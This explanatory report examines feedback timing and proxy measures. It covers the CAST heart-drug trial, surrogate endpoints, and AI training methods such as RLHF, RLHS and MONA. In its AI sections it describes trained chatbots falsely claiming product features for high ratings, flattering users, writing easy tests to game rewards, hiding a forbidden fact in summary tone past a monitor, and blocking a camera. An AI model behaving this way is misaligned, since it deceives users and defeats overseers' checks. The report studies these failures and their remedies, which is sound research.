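Since 2025, commentators have asked whether newer AI systems are bringing back the fast inner loop that Pope thought was missing. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses the term "optimization slack" for how far an inner learner can develop before the outer process corrects it. It suggests that slack might be measured by the amount of unsupervised computation between rewards, as in a long chain of reasoning, but reports no measurements.

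Pope's figure of 1.2 billion brain updates is 120,000 times the number of steps in a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens, and 1,200 times the number in an attempt of a million tokens. The steps also differ in kind, because the model's parameters stay fixed while it writes. After the attempt, training can change the probability of every token in the reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot alter an animal's thoughts. The model also carries what its parameters have retained into the next attempt, including its knowledge of human values. But a single verdict on the whole attempt can strengthen bad reasoning that happened to reach a good result.

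The comparison with human culture is closer for models that have memory. Without it, a model loses what it learns during a task unless training puts it into the parameters, much as an animal's discoveries die with it. An agent that keeps notes can build on earlier tasks without an update from its developer. If the agent did 50 tasks a day and its developer reviewed the notes every 90 days, a mistaken lesson from the first day could affect about 4,500 tasks. A commenter on the same essay proposed a case that resembles human history more closely, in which copies of a model cannot exchange notes during training but can do so afterwards. Knowledge could then accumulate in a way that training had never tested. Developers have an advantage over evolution here if the agent writes its notes in ordinary language, because they can read the notes and delete them.

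A system that keeps updating its parameters during use would come closer still. Its inner loop might respond within minutes to users' approval or to completed tasks, while the developer's evaluations arrived weeks later. Until then, the system would learn from proxies. Pope himself warns of a related process, in which AI systems repeatedly select or rewrite the data on which their successors train, and the feedback could take them away from values compatible with human ones. He considers this the riskier of his two routes to very fast progress, but he thinks the risk is manageable, and he sees no reserve of unused learning as large as the one that culture released in humans.

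Measuring slack would not settle the dispute. As one reply to the essay points out, people on Pope's side would change their minds if they saw a lot of slack, but seeing only a little would not reassure people on Soares's side. They doubt that developers can and will use the opportunity to correct a system. The essay also proposes an experiment in which researchers would train one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then compare how well their alignment carries over to a new situation. To isolate the effect of frequency, both agents would have to train on the same cases. Otherwise the agent with more feedback might do better because it had seen more cases that distinguish the intended aim from other possible aims.

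## Heart drugs judged by an early sign

Quick feedback can entrench an error if it comes from a poor proxy. In the 1980s, doctors treating survivors of heart attacks could see within days how a drug affected the heartbeat, but they would have had to follow a large group of patients for months or years to learn whether it improved survival. They relied on the heartbeat, and a trial later found that two of the drugs that performed best on this measure more than doubled the death rate.

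### Why doctors trusted the proxy

Between 8% and 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. About half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that arrhythmias (disturbed heart rhythms) caused them. Many survivors also had premature beats, which are extra contractions of the heart's lower chambers, often without symptoms. DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that patients with more of these beats had a fourfold higher death rate. A drug that removed the beats therefore seemed likely to prevent deaths.

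In a pilot study of 502 patients, success meant at least 70% fewer premature beats and 90% fewer runs of them. *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) gives success rates of 83% for flecainide, 70% for encainide and 37% for a placebo. Premature beats became less common in the placebo group within a few weeks, so a doctor without a comparison group would have credited a drug with some improvement it hadn't caused.

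The proxy also made trials much smaller. By the formula used for the door seals, fewer than 20 patients per group are enough to tell a success rate of 83% from one of 37%. The designers of the later trial hoped to cut sudden deaths over three years from 11% to about 7.7%. Detecting that takes about 1,200 patients per group, each followed for three years.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved encainide and flecainide for serious arrhythmias, but many doctors also prescribed them for milder ones. In the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) wrote that advertisements had played down the drugs' known ability to cause arrhythmias. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the drugs by April 1989. Earlier trials had not shown that similar drugs prevented deaths, but most of those trials were small and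 did not select patients with frequent premature beats.

### What the comparison with placebo found

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. If a drug reduced the premature beats by at least 80%, the researchers randomly assigned the patient to that drug or to a matching placebo. Every patient assigned to a drug had therefore already done well on it by the proxy.

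By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first stage and 1,727 had responded to a drug. Of these, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
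| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Late reports raised the totals to 63 deaths and cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs failed to prevent fatal arrhythmias, and deaths and arrests from other heart problems were also more common, with 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

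An individual doctor could hardly have noticed this. Among 50 such patients on the drugs, there would have been two or three extra deaths in ten months, and the doctor would have expected some deaths anyway. By the formula, detecting the difference reliably takes about 365 patients per group. If the same excess had applied to all 200,000 users, there would have been about 9,300 extra deaths in ten months, but many of those users were taking the drugs for other conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by extending the trial's result to heart conditions it had not studied.

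### The decision to stop

An independent board monitored the results. The investigators had planned to test only whether the drugs helped, but before enrolment began the board added an advisory limit for harm. In September 1988 the board saw the first results, for 1,147 patients, with the groups labelled only X and Y. Group X had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and group Y had 19 among 571. These 22 deaths were about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial. The board judged them too few to act on, did not ask which group was which, and planned to meet again in six months.

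In late January 1989 the trial's coordinating centre, which summarised the data every month, warned the sponsor that the difference had grown. The board learned on 2 March that the drugs were doing worse than placebo. It asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. In mid-April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

DeMets and Friedman point out that September's count of 3 deaths on placebo against 19 on the drugs would have crossed the limit for harm if the board had applied it. But the clinics had been slow to report some deaths, and the complete count at that time was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. Seven of the ten placebo deaths were missing, compared with three of the 22 on the drugs, so the drugs looked even worse than they were. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have been right about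 the drugs, but it might later have had to explain why its evidence had weakened.

The trial's comparison with placebo also left out anyone a drug killed within days, because everyone took a drug during the first stage. Among patients who got through that stage, moricizine had looked slightly better than placebo. When the researchers continued with moricizine alone, they corrected the flaw by assigning some patients to placebo from the first day. In the first two weeks there were 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and three on placebo. The researchers stopped that trial too, in the summer of 1991.

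### How a proxy can improve while more patients die

A drug's effect on survival is the sum of its effect through the proxy and its effect through every other route. If removing premature beats prevented one death per 100 patients but the drugs caused six in other ways, there would be five more deaths per 100 even though the drugs did very well on the proxy. The trial measured only the total effect, so it doesn't show whether removing the beats prevented any deaths. The beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them would not help the patient.

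How encainide and flecainide cause harm is still uncertain. They block the channels through which sodium enters heart muscle cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that in the trial the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients whose heart attack had left no Q wave, and by 1.7 in patients with one. A Q wave is a feature of the heart's electrical trace that often indicates a larger scar. The difference suggests that a shortage of blood to part of the heart, rather than old scarring, makes the drugs most dangerous. However, the trial had fewer than 100 deaths in total, so a comparison between subgroups is weak evidence.

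A drug can also help patients in ways the proxy doesn't measure. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drugs, improved survival after heart attacks, and Maloney notes that this was apparently unrelated to any reduction in premature beats. Doctors who judged drugs only by their effect on those beats would have underrated beta blockers.

### Prentice's criterion

In April 1989, the month the board stopped the two drugs, a statistics journal published a strict definition of a valid proxy. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for a difference between treatments on the proxy should also be a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. The main condition for this is

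death rate at time t, given proxy history and treatment = death rate at time t, given proxy history

Patients whose proxy has developed in the same way must have the same risk of death, whichever treatment they received. The proxy must also predict the true outcome, and the treatment's effects on the proxy must not average out to zero across patients.

A simplified calculation shows where the heart drugs fail. Suppose 4% of patients with many premature beats die and 1% of those with few, in line with the fourfold difference. In the pilot study, flecainide suppressed the beats in 83% of patients and the placebo in 37%. If the condition held, the death rates would be

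- on flecainide, 0.83 × 1% + 0.17 × 4% = 1.5%
- on placebo, 0.37 × 1% + 0.63 × 4% = 2.9%

In the trial, 3.0% of patients on placebo died, close to the prediction, but 7.7% of those on the drugs died. A mixture of patients with risks of 1% and 4% cannot have a death rate above 4%, so the drugs must have changed the risk at a given number of beats, which violates the condition.

Prentice stressed that a proxy is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a good proxy for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He also warned that, for a proxy to be valid, treatments must not affect mortality through pathways that bypass it. Patients with more premature beats died more often, but this could not rule out such a pathway, because those patients were not taking these drugs.

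The criterion is hard to use before the true outcome is known. To check it for a new drug, researchers need data on deaths among people who take that drug, but they wanted the proxy to avoid waiting for those data. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

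### Combining several early measures

One early measure is likely to miss some of the routes by which a treatment works, and several together may miss fewer. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them by using each person's early results to predict the late outcome. The method needs two sets of data. The experiment records who received the treatment and the early measures, S, but not the late outcome, Y. Older data on other people record S and Y but not the treatment. X stands for characteristics that people had before treatment, such as age. The index is

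μ(s, x) = average Y among people in the older data with S = s and X = x

In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect on the late outcome is then

average μ in the treated group − average μ in the control group

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. In the older data, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If these relationships are linear, the estimated effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

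The estimate is right if three assumptions hold:

1. People with the same X were equally likely to do well whichever group they were in. Random assignment ensures this.
2. The treatment tells nothing about Y beyond what S and X already tell. This is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measures together.
3. The relationship of Y to S and X is the same in both sets of data.

Neither set of data contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so the data cannot reveal a failure of the last two assumptions. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict sales. If the older data come from informative advertisements, people who clicked often bought the product. A clickbait advertisement then gets many clicks and a high predicted effect but sells nothing. Similarly, an AI system's advice can earn a high rating before the user has tried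 it. In the advertising example, adding time spent on the shop's website would reduce the error, because people who clicked out of curiosity soon leave.

To test the method, Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They hid the late results for one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them. For the older data they used three other sites, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and hid which people there had received training. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they closely estimated the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the actual late results. Matching that precision with the actual results would take an experiment with about 2.4 times as many people. This estimate is more precise because it leaves out chance events that affect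 employment after the first six quarters.

That precision is useful only if the assumptions hold, since a biased estimate can also have a small standard error. The test also favours the method, because the four sites ran versions of the same programme. Athey and colleagues needed the nine-year results to see that six quarters were enough. They propose that researchers build a library of early measures that have predicted late outcomes in several studies, and reuse them for similar programmes.

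Hidden causes can also distort these estimates. Motivated people may find work sooner and keep it longer, so older data can exaggerate how much an early job improves later employment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such causes lead the index to overestimate long-term effects, and that a website change may even raise short-term engagement while fewer users stay in the long run. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for such cases.

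*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the index on a larger scale at Netflix. It compared decisions based on the index with those the company would have made from two-month results. Of the changes the index recommended, 79% also passed on the two-month results, and the index recommended 65% of all the changes that passed. Two months is still short compared with nine years, and the two-month results contain chance errors of their own.

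An index that included more early measures might still have missed the danger to the heart patients. By the end of the trial, the drug and placebo groups did not differ noticeably in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or other non-fatal problems.

### What waiting costs

Regulators still often accept proxies, because patients may die while waiting for a trial to show whether a drug prevents deaths. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a proxy that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The agency approved several HIV drugs based on measures such as the number of immune cells in the blood, and combinations of HIV drugs later proved to save many lives.

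The record for cancer drugs is mixed. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) lengthened or improved patients' lives. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine received it without such evidence, often because the drug delayed tumour growth. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. Some of the 26 uses without proven benefit may still benefit patients, because in many cancer trials the control group receives the new drug once their disease gets worse, which can hide a gain in survival.

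Whether early approval saves lives depends on how often the proxy is wrong and how much harm results. If a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a working drug would prevent 20% of those deaths, waiting four more years for proof means 8,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. If 43% of drugs work and the rest do nothing, early approval saves an average of 860 lives per drug per year. But a drug that multiplied deaths by 2.5, as encainide and flecainide did in the trial, would cause 15,000 extra deaths a year. In this example, early approval does more harm than good if more than about 6% of the drugs are that dangerous.

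This calculation assumes that the confirmatory trial takes equally long whether or not the drug is approved first. It may take longer after approval, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial where they might receive a placebo. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require companies to start the confirmatory trial before it grants accelerated approval.

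## Rating an AI's advice before or after its consequences

People usually rate an AI assistant's advice at the end of the conversation, before anyone has acted on it. Like the doctors who judged heart drugs by their effect on the heartbeat, they rely on an early sign. The assistant can therefore raise its rating by making the rater expect more from the advice than it will deliver.

### How ratings train a language model

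Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such ratings as an evaluation signal. In its standard form it has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices.
3. The language model trains by reinforcement learning to write answers with high scores.

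The reward model assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. In the third step, the language model learns to maximise the average of

r − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

The second term discourages answers that the original model would hardly ever have written, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons.

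The reward model can give immediate feedback on new answers, but the accuracy of that feedback depends on how well people can judge advice they haven't yet used. Someone who rates a recipe without cooking it is predicting how it will turn out, and a confident description may raise the rating without improving the food.

### A false claim in a television shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in a simulated online shop. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). The customer can't see the prices or features and has to ask a chatbot, which has this information:

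| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that television B had 8K and recommended it as the most affordable choice, so the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with the researchers' alternative method recommended television C to another customer. When the conversations ended, the first customer expected an 8K television for $1,010 and the second expected one for $1,438, so the first had more reason to be pleased. If B turns out not to have 8K, the first customer has bought the wrong television.

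Liang and colleagues gave each decision a utility to measure its true outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Here C scores 1, A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and B scores −1 if it lacks 8K.

The incentive to mislead is strong when the shop has nothing suitable. An honest chatbot then has to disappoint the customer, who leaves with a utility of 0, whereas one that falsely promises 8K may get a good rating even though the purchase has a utility of −1. In one such case, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did.

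### Showing the outcome before asking for the rating

The alternative method is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer consults the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the consequences, such as the customer finding that the television lacks 8K. The customer says which shop gave better service only after this step, and training uses that comparison as in ordinary RLHF. Nobody has to wait for a real outcome or make a bad purchase to produce the training data.

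Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test cases. In the main version, called partial hindsight, customers learned only about the item they had bought. In another version, called oracle hindsight, they received full information about the outcome.

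With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Average utility would have been 0 if every customer had bought nothing. With partial hindsight, it was 0.18.

The training also affected performance outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate shopping ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The drop from 0.44 to 0.43 is tiny, but on another test for made-up facts, based on answering questions, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.50 with immediate ratings and was 0.58 with hindsight.

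Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

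| | Trained on immediate ratings | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings would have given a company almost no reason to prefer either chatbot. It would need about 6,200 of them per chatbot to detect a difference of 0.05 reliably (using the formula for the door seals, with the variances of the ratings in place of p(1 − p)), and would then choose the worse chatbot. With ratings given after the outcome, about 25 per chatbot would be enough.

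The experiment was a simplified version of giving advice. Participants spent about five minutes reading answers the chatbots had written beforehand and choosing items for an imaginary purchase. People in the same scenario saw answers from the same small set, so 100 people per chatbot provide less evidence than 100 separate shopping problems would. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of RLHS, and the effect might differ in models much larger than those tested.

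### How accurate the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can make mistakes and still remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead. Their argument assumes that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's input.

Suppose a simulated customer gives a rating of +1 after buying a suitable item, −1 after buying an unsuitable one and 0 after buying nothing. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome for 20% of purchases, regardless of what the chatbot said, a suitable item averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and an unsuitable one averages −0.6. These errors weaken the signal, but honest advice still gets a higher average rating. If the simulator instead bases its ratings on the conversation and treats false claims as true 60% of the time, an unsuitable item averages 0.6 − 0.4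 = 0.2, so lying about it gets a higher rating than admitting that the shop has nothing suitable, which gets 0.

A chatbot can still have an incentive to exploit the simulator even when the simulator doesn't take its words into account, because the chatbot influences which item the customer buys and therefore which outcome the simulator has to predict. If the simulator always overrates the batteries of one brand of laptop, the chatbot can earn good ratings by steering customers towards that brand.

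Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. Average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. This supports their claim for simple outcomes, such as whether a television has a certain feature. Predicting whether someone will be happy in a new career is much harder, and a simulator's errors in such cases are more likely to favour particular kinds of advice.

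The simulation also has to extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps after the advice, it misjudges the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0. The proof covers only what happens after the simulation ends, so it doesn't limit the effect of errors within it.

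Partial hindsight can also leave out information the customer needs to rate the advice. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought A, for a utility of 770/950 = 0.81. A customer who learned only that A had adjustable racks would have no reason to lower the rating. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method, because it may still reward a chatbot for hiding or misstating prices.

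The simulated raters are another possible source of error. In a separate check on ten scenarios, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time, and its actions matched people's in 95% of cases. But ten matches out of ten would still occur about 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 74%. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that language models playing students with a particular misconception tended to drop it after feedback and solve the problem again, even when the feedback addressed a different misconception. A simulated customer may likewise stop being misled when a person would not.

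### Asking real users again later

Developers could avoid the simulator by waiting for real consequences. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation and later to reconsider their rating. The second prompt appears when the user opens an email that seems related to the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a discussion of travel plans.

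Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in eight. One participant was completely confident in ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed the policy.

The drop in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and none of the other four measures reached the usual threshold of 0.05. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would have a 21% chance of producing at least one result this strong. The 71 pairs of ratings came from only eight people, and 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective outcomes and couldn't rule out hindsight bias, in which people judge earlier advice by what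 they have learned since. They didn't train a model on the ratings.

If a developer updated a model daily, a 44-hour delay would span about two updates, which is short compared with the delays in this report's other examples. Collecting enough late ratings from a representative group of users is harder. A traveller who gives up on a confusing itinerary may never receive a booking confirmation, so the extension may never prompt them to rate the advice that failed.

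A quicker option is to ask raters to think ahead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a study in which participants ranked six answers twice, first by what the person seeking advice would most want at that moment, then by what would help most in the longer run. This may reduce the reward for comforting but useless advice. But the second ranking is still a forecast, as noted in the study, and a misleading answer can influence it too.

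Even real hindsight can fail if the user never discovers the error. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to make judgements or take actions at odds with their own values. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A related problem led OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

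In about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it, sometimes immediately. A later rating would probably have reflected their regret. In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted ideas and seemed to act on them, in some cases ending relationships or losing money. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended, so they might have rated the advice highly even after its consequences.

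### Rewarding each step by its prospects

Google DeepMind researchers proposed the opposite arrangement in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as RLHS. *MONA* addresses agents that take several actions in a row and learn to exploit the final reward. An early action may look harmless and earn little, but make it possible to collect an undeserved reward later. *MONA* calls this multi-step reward hacking when it requires at least two actions.

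Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes these later rewards and trains the agent to maximise

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another AI system, but must not base the estimate on the action's actual results. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises the value of each step. The agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that would earn reward later, because later rewards don't affect the training of earlier steps.

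In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model graded each test for validity and correctness, but not for how well the tests covered the task. For example, if the task were to recognise prime numbers, the first model could test only numbers that aren't prime, such as 4, 6 and 8. The tests would be correct, but a program that always answers "not prime" would pass them all.

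Suppose a varied set of tests and an easy set each earn 1 point for quality, but the program passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a total of 1.6 for the varied set and 2 for the easy set, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA gives each set 1 point at the first step, so it doesn't favour the easy one.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times for each method. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward in training, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same grades, so MONA's advantage came only from not passing later rewards back to earlier steps.

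In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its own summaries. It was supposed to ignore one fact about the applicant, though using it would have improved its reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the fact through the tone of the summary, which a monitoring model didn't detect. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and it made about as many correct decisions as possible without that fact.

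The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If pushing in one box without blocking the camera takes six steps, the agent earns 0.94 points. If blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 16, it earns 1.84. An agent trained to maximise its total reward learned to block the camera. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and the overseer saw no value in it.

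Approval resembles the progress rewards that designers use in reward shaping, but MONA uses it to change which policy is best. What the agent learns therefore depends heavily on the overseer's judgement. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agent would still do best by blocking the camera.

### What the overseer costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good plan that its overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning this move, because its overseers would have seen little value in it. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still usually detect and correct reward hacking.

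A compromise is to count rewards for a limited number of future steps. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's estimates were noisy, but too long a horizon brought back the camera trick.

Giving the overseer better information can also make the method less safe. Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model read each loan summary and make a decision, then based approval of the summary on that decision. The model being trained learned to influence the decision through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. They therefore prefer overseers who predict whether an action will help. Letting overseers observe simulated outcomes is less safe, and if they use the real outcome as the reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

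*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines the third experiment. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures confirm the original result but don't show that a new experiment would reproduce it.

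Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended behaviour and hacking. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer would prevent hacking in a competent agent.

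### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

RLHS and MONA favour opposite timing because they address different failures:

| | One misleading answer | A trick that takes several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by foresight | Rewards the answer if the rater believes it | Rewards each step only if the overseer expects it to help |
| Rating by hindsight | Penalises the answer if its harm is visible | Rewards the whole trick if the outcome looks good |

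MONA wouldn't help in the television shop, because the false claim about option B is a single step and an overseer who believed it would approve it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent assistants from telling users what they want to hear, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

They also argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it is safer than RLHS to keep foresight feedback and prevent individual misleading answers in other ways. One possibility is to give overseers AI tools for checking claims. In the shop example, an overseer who could look up the resolution of option B would reject the chatbot's answer without waiting for the customer to unpack the television.

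Their loan experiment also suggests a possible weakness in RLHS. In both, the model being trained writes something, another agent acts on it, and the result determines the reward. A chatbot trained with RLHS could therefore learn to steer customers towards purchases whose faults the simulation doesn't reveal. The dishwasher customer who never heard about the cheaper option is a mild example. But neither group tested its method on the other's problem, so we have no direct evidence of how often this would happen or how much a better overseer would help.

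Hindsight seems the better choice when the result of the advice is easy to check and hard for the AI to disguise. Foresight is safer for an agent that can interfere with how its results are measured, as in Camera Dropbox, if the overseer understands the individual steps. Many real tasks combine both problems. An agent that manages someone's savings for a year could mislead its client in a single message, and could also hide losses until after the annual review.

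A developer who trains on foresight can still use later outcomes to check the overseers, and can give more weight in future training to those whose forecasts are right more often. The reward would then depend indirectly on outcomes, which would bring back some of the risk. If the agent had learned to make bad results look good, the developer would give more weight to the overseers the agent had fooled.

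## How long AI developers took to notice errors

Ratings can reward the wrong behaviour for a long time before the developer who chose them finds out. A training run may update a model every minute, but the developer changes the reward, the data or the test set-up only after somebody notices a fault. At that rate, a faulty reward that goes unnoticed for ten days influences 14,400 updates. The developer's corrections form a slower feedback loop around the training run, which relies on test results, users' complaints and security alerts.

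The time to notice runs from the error until someone at the developer recognises it, so it includes the first three of the four parts of correction time. The time to act runs from that recognition until the faulty behaviour stops. The time to disclose starts at the same point but ends when the developer tells the people affected or the public, who may need to protect themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

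In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks.

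OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, with separate reward signals for qualities like correctness, helpfulness and safety. This time it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

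An invented example shows how two changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the candid answer earns more as long as

0.2 × (1 − w) > 0.3 × w

which means a share below 40%. A change that raises the share from 0 to 25% leaves the candid answer ahead, and so does a second change of the same size on its own. Both together raise the share to 50%, and training then favours flattery.

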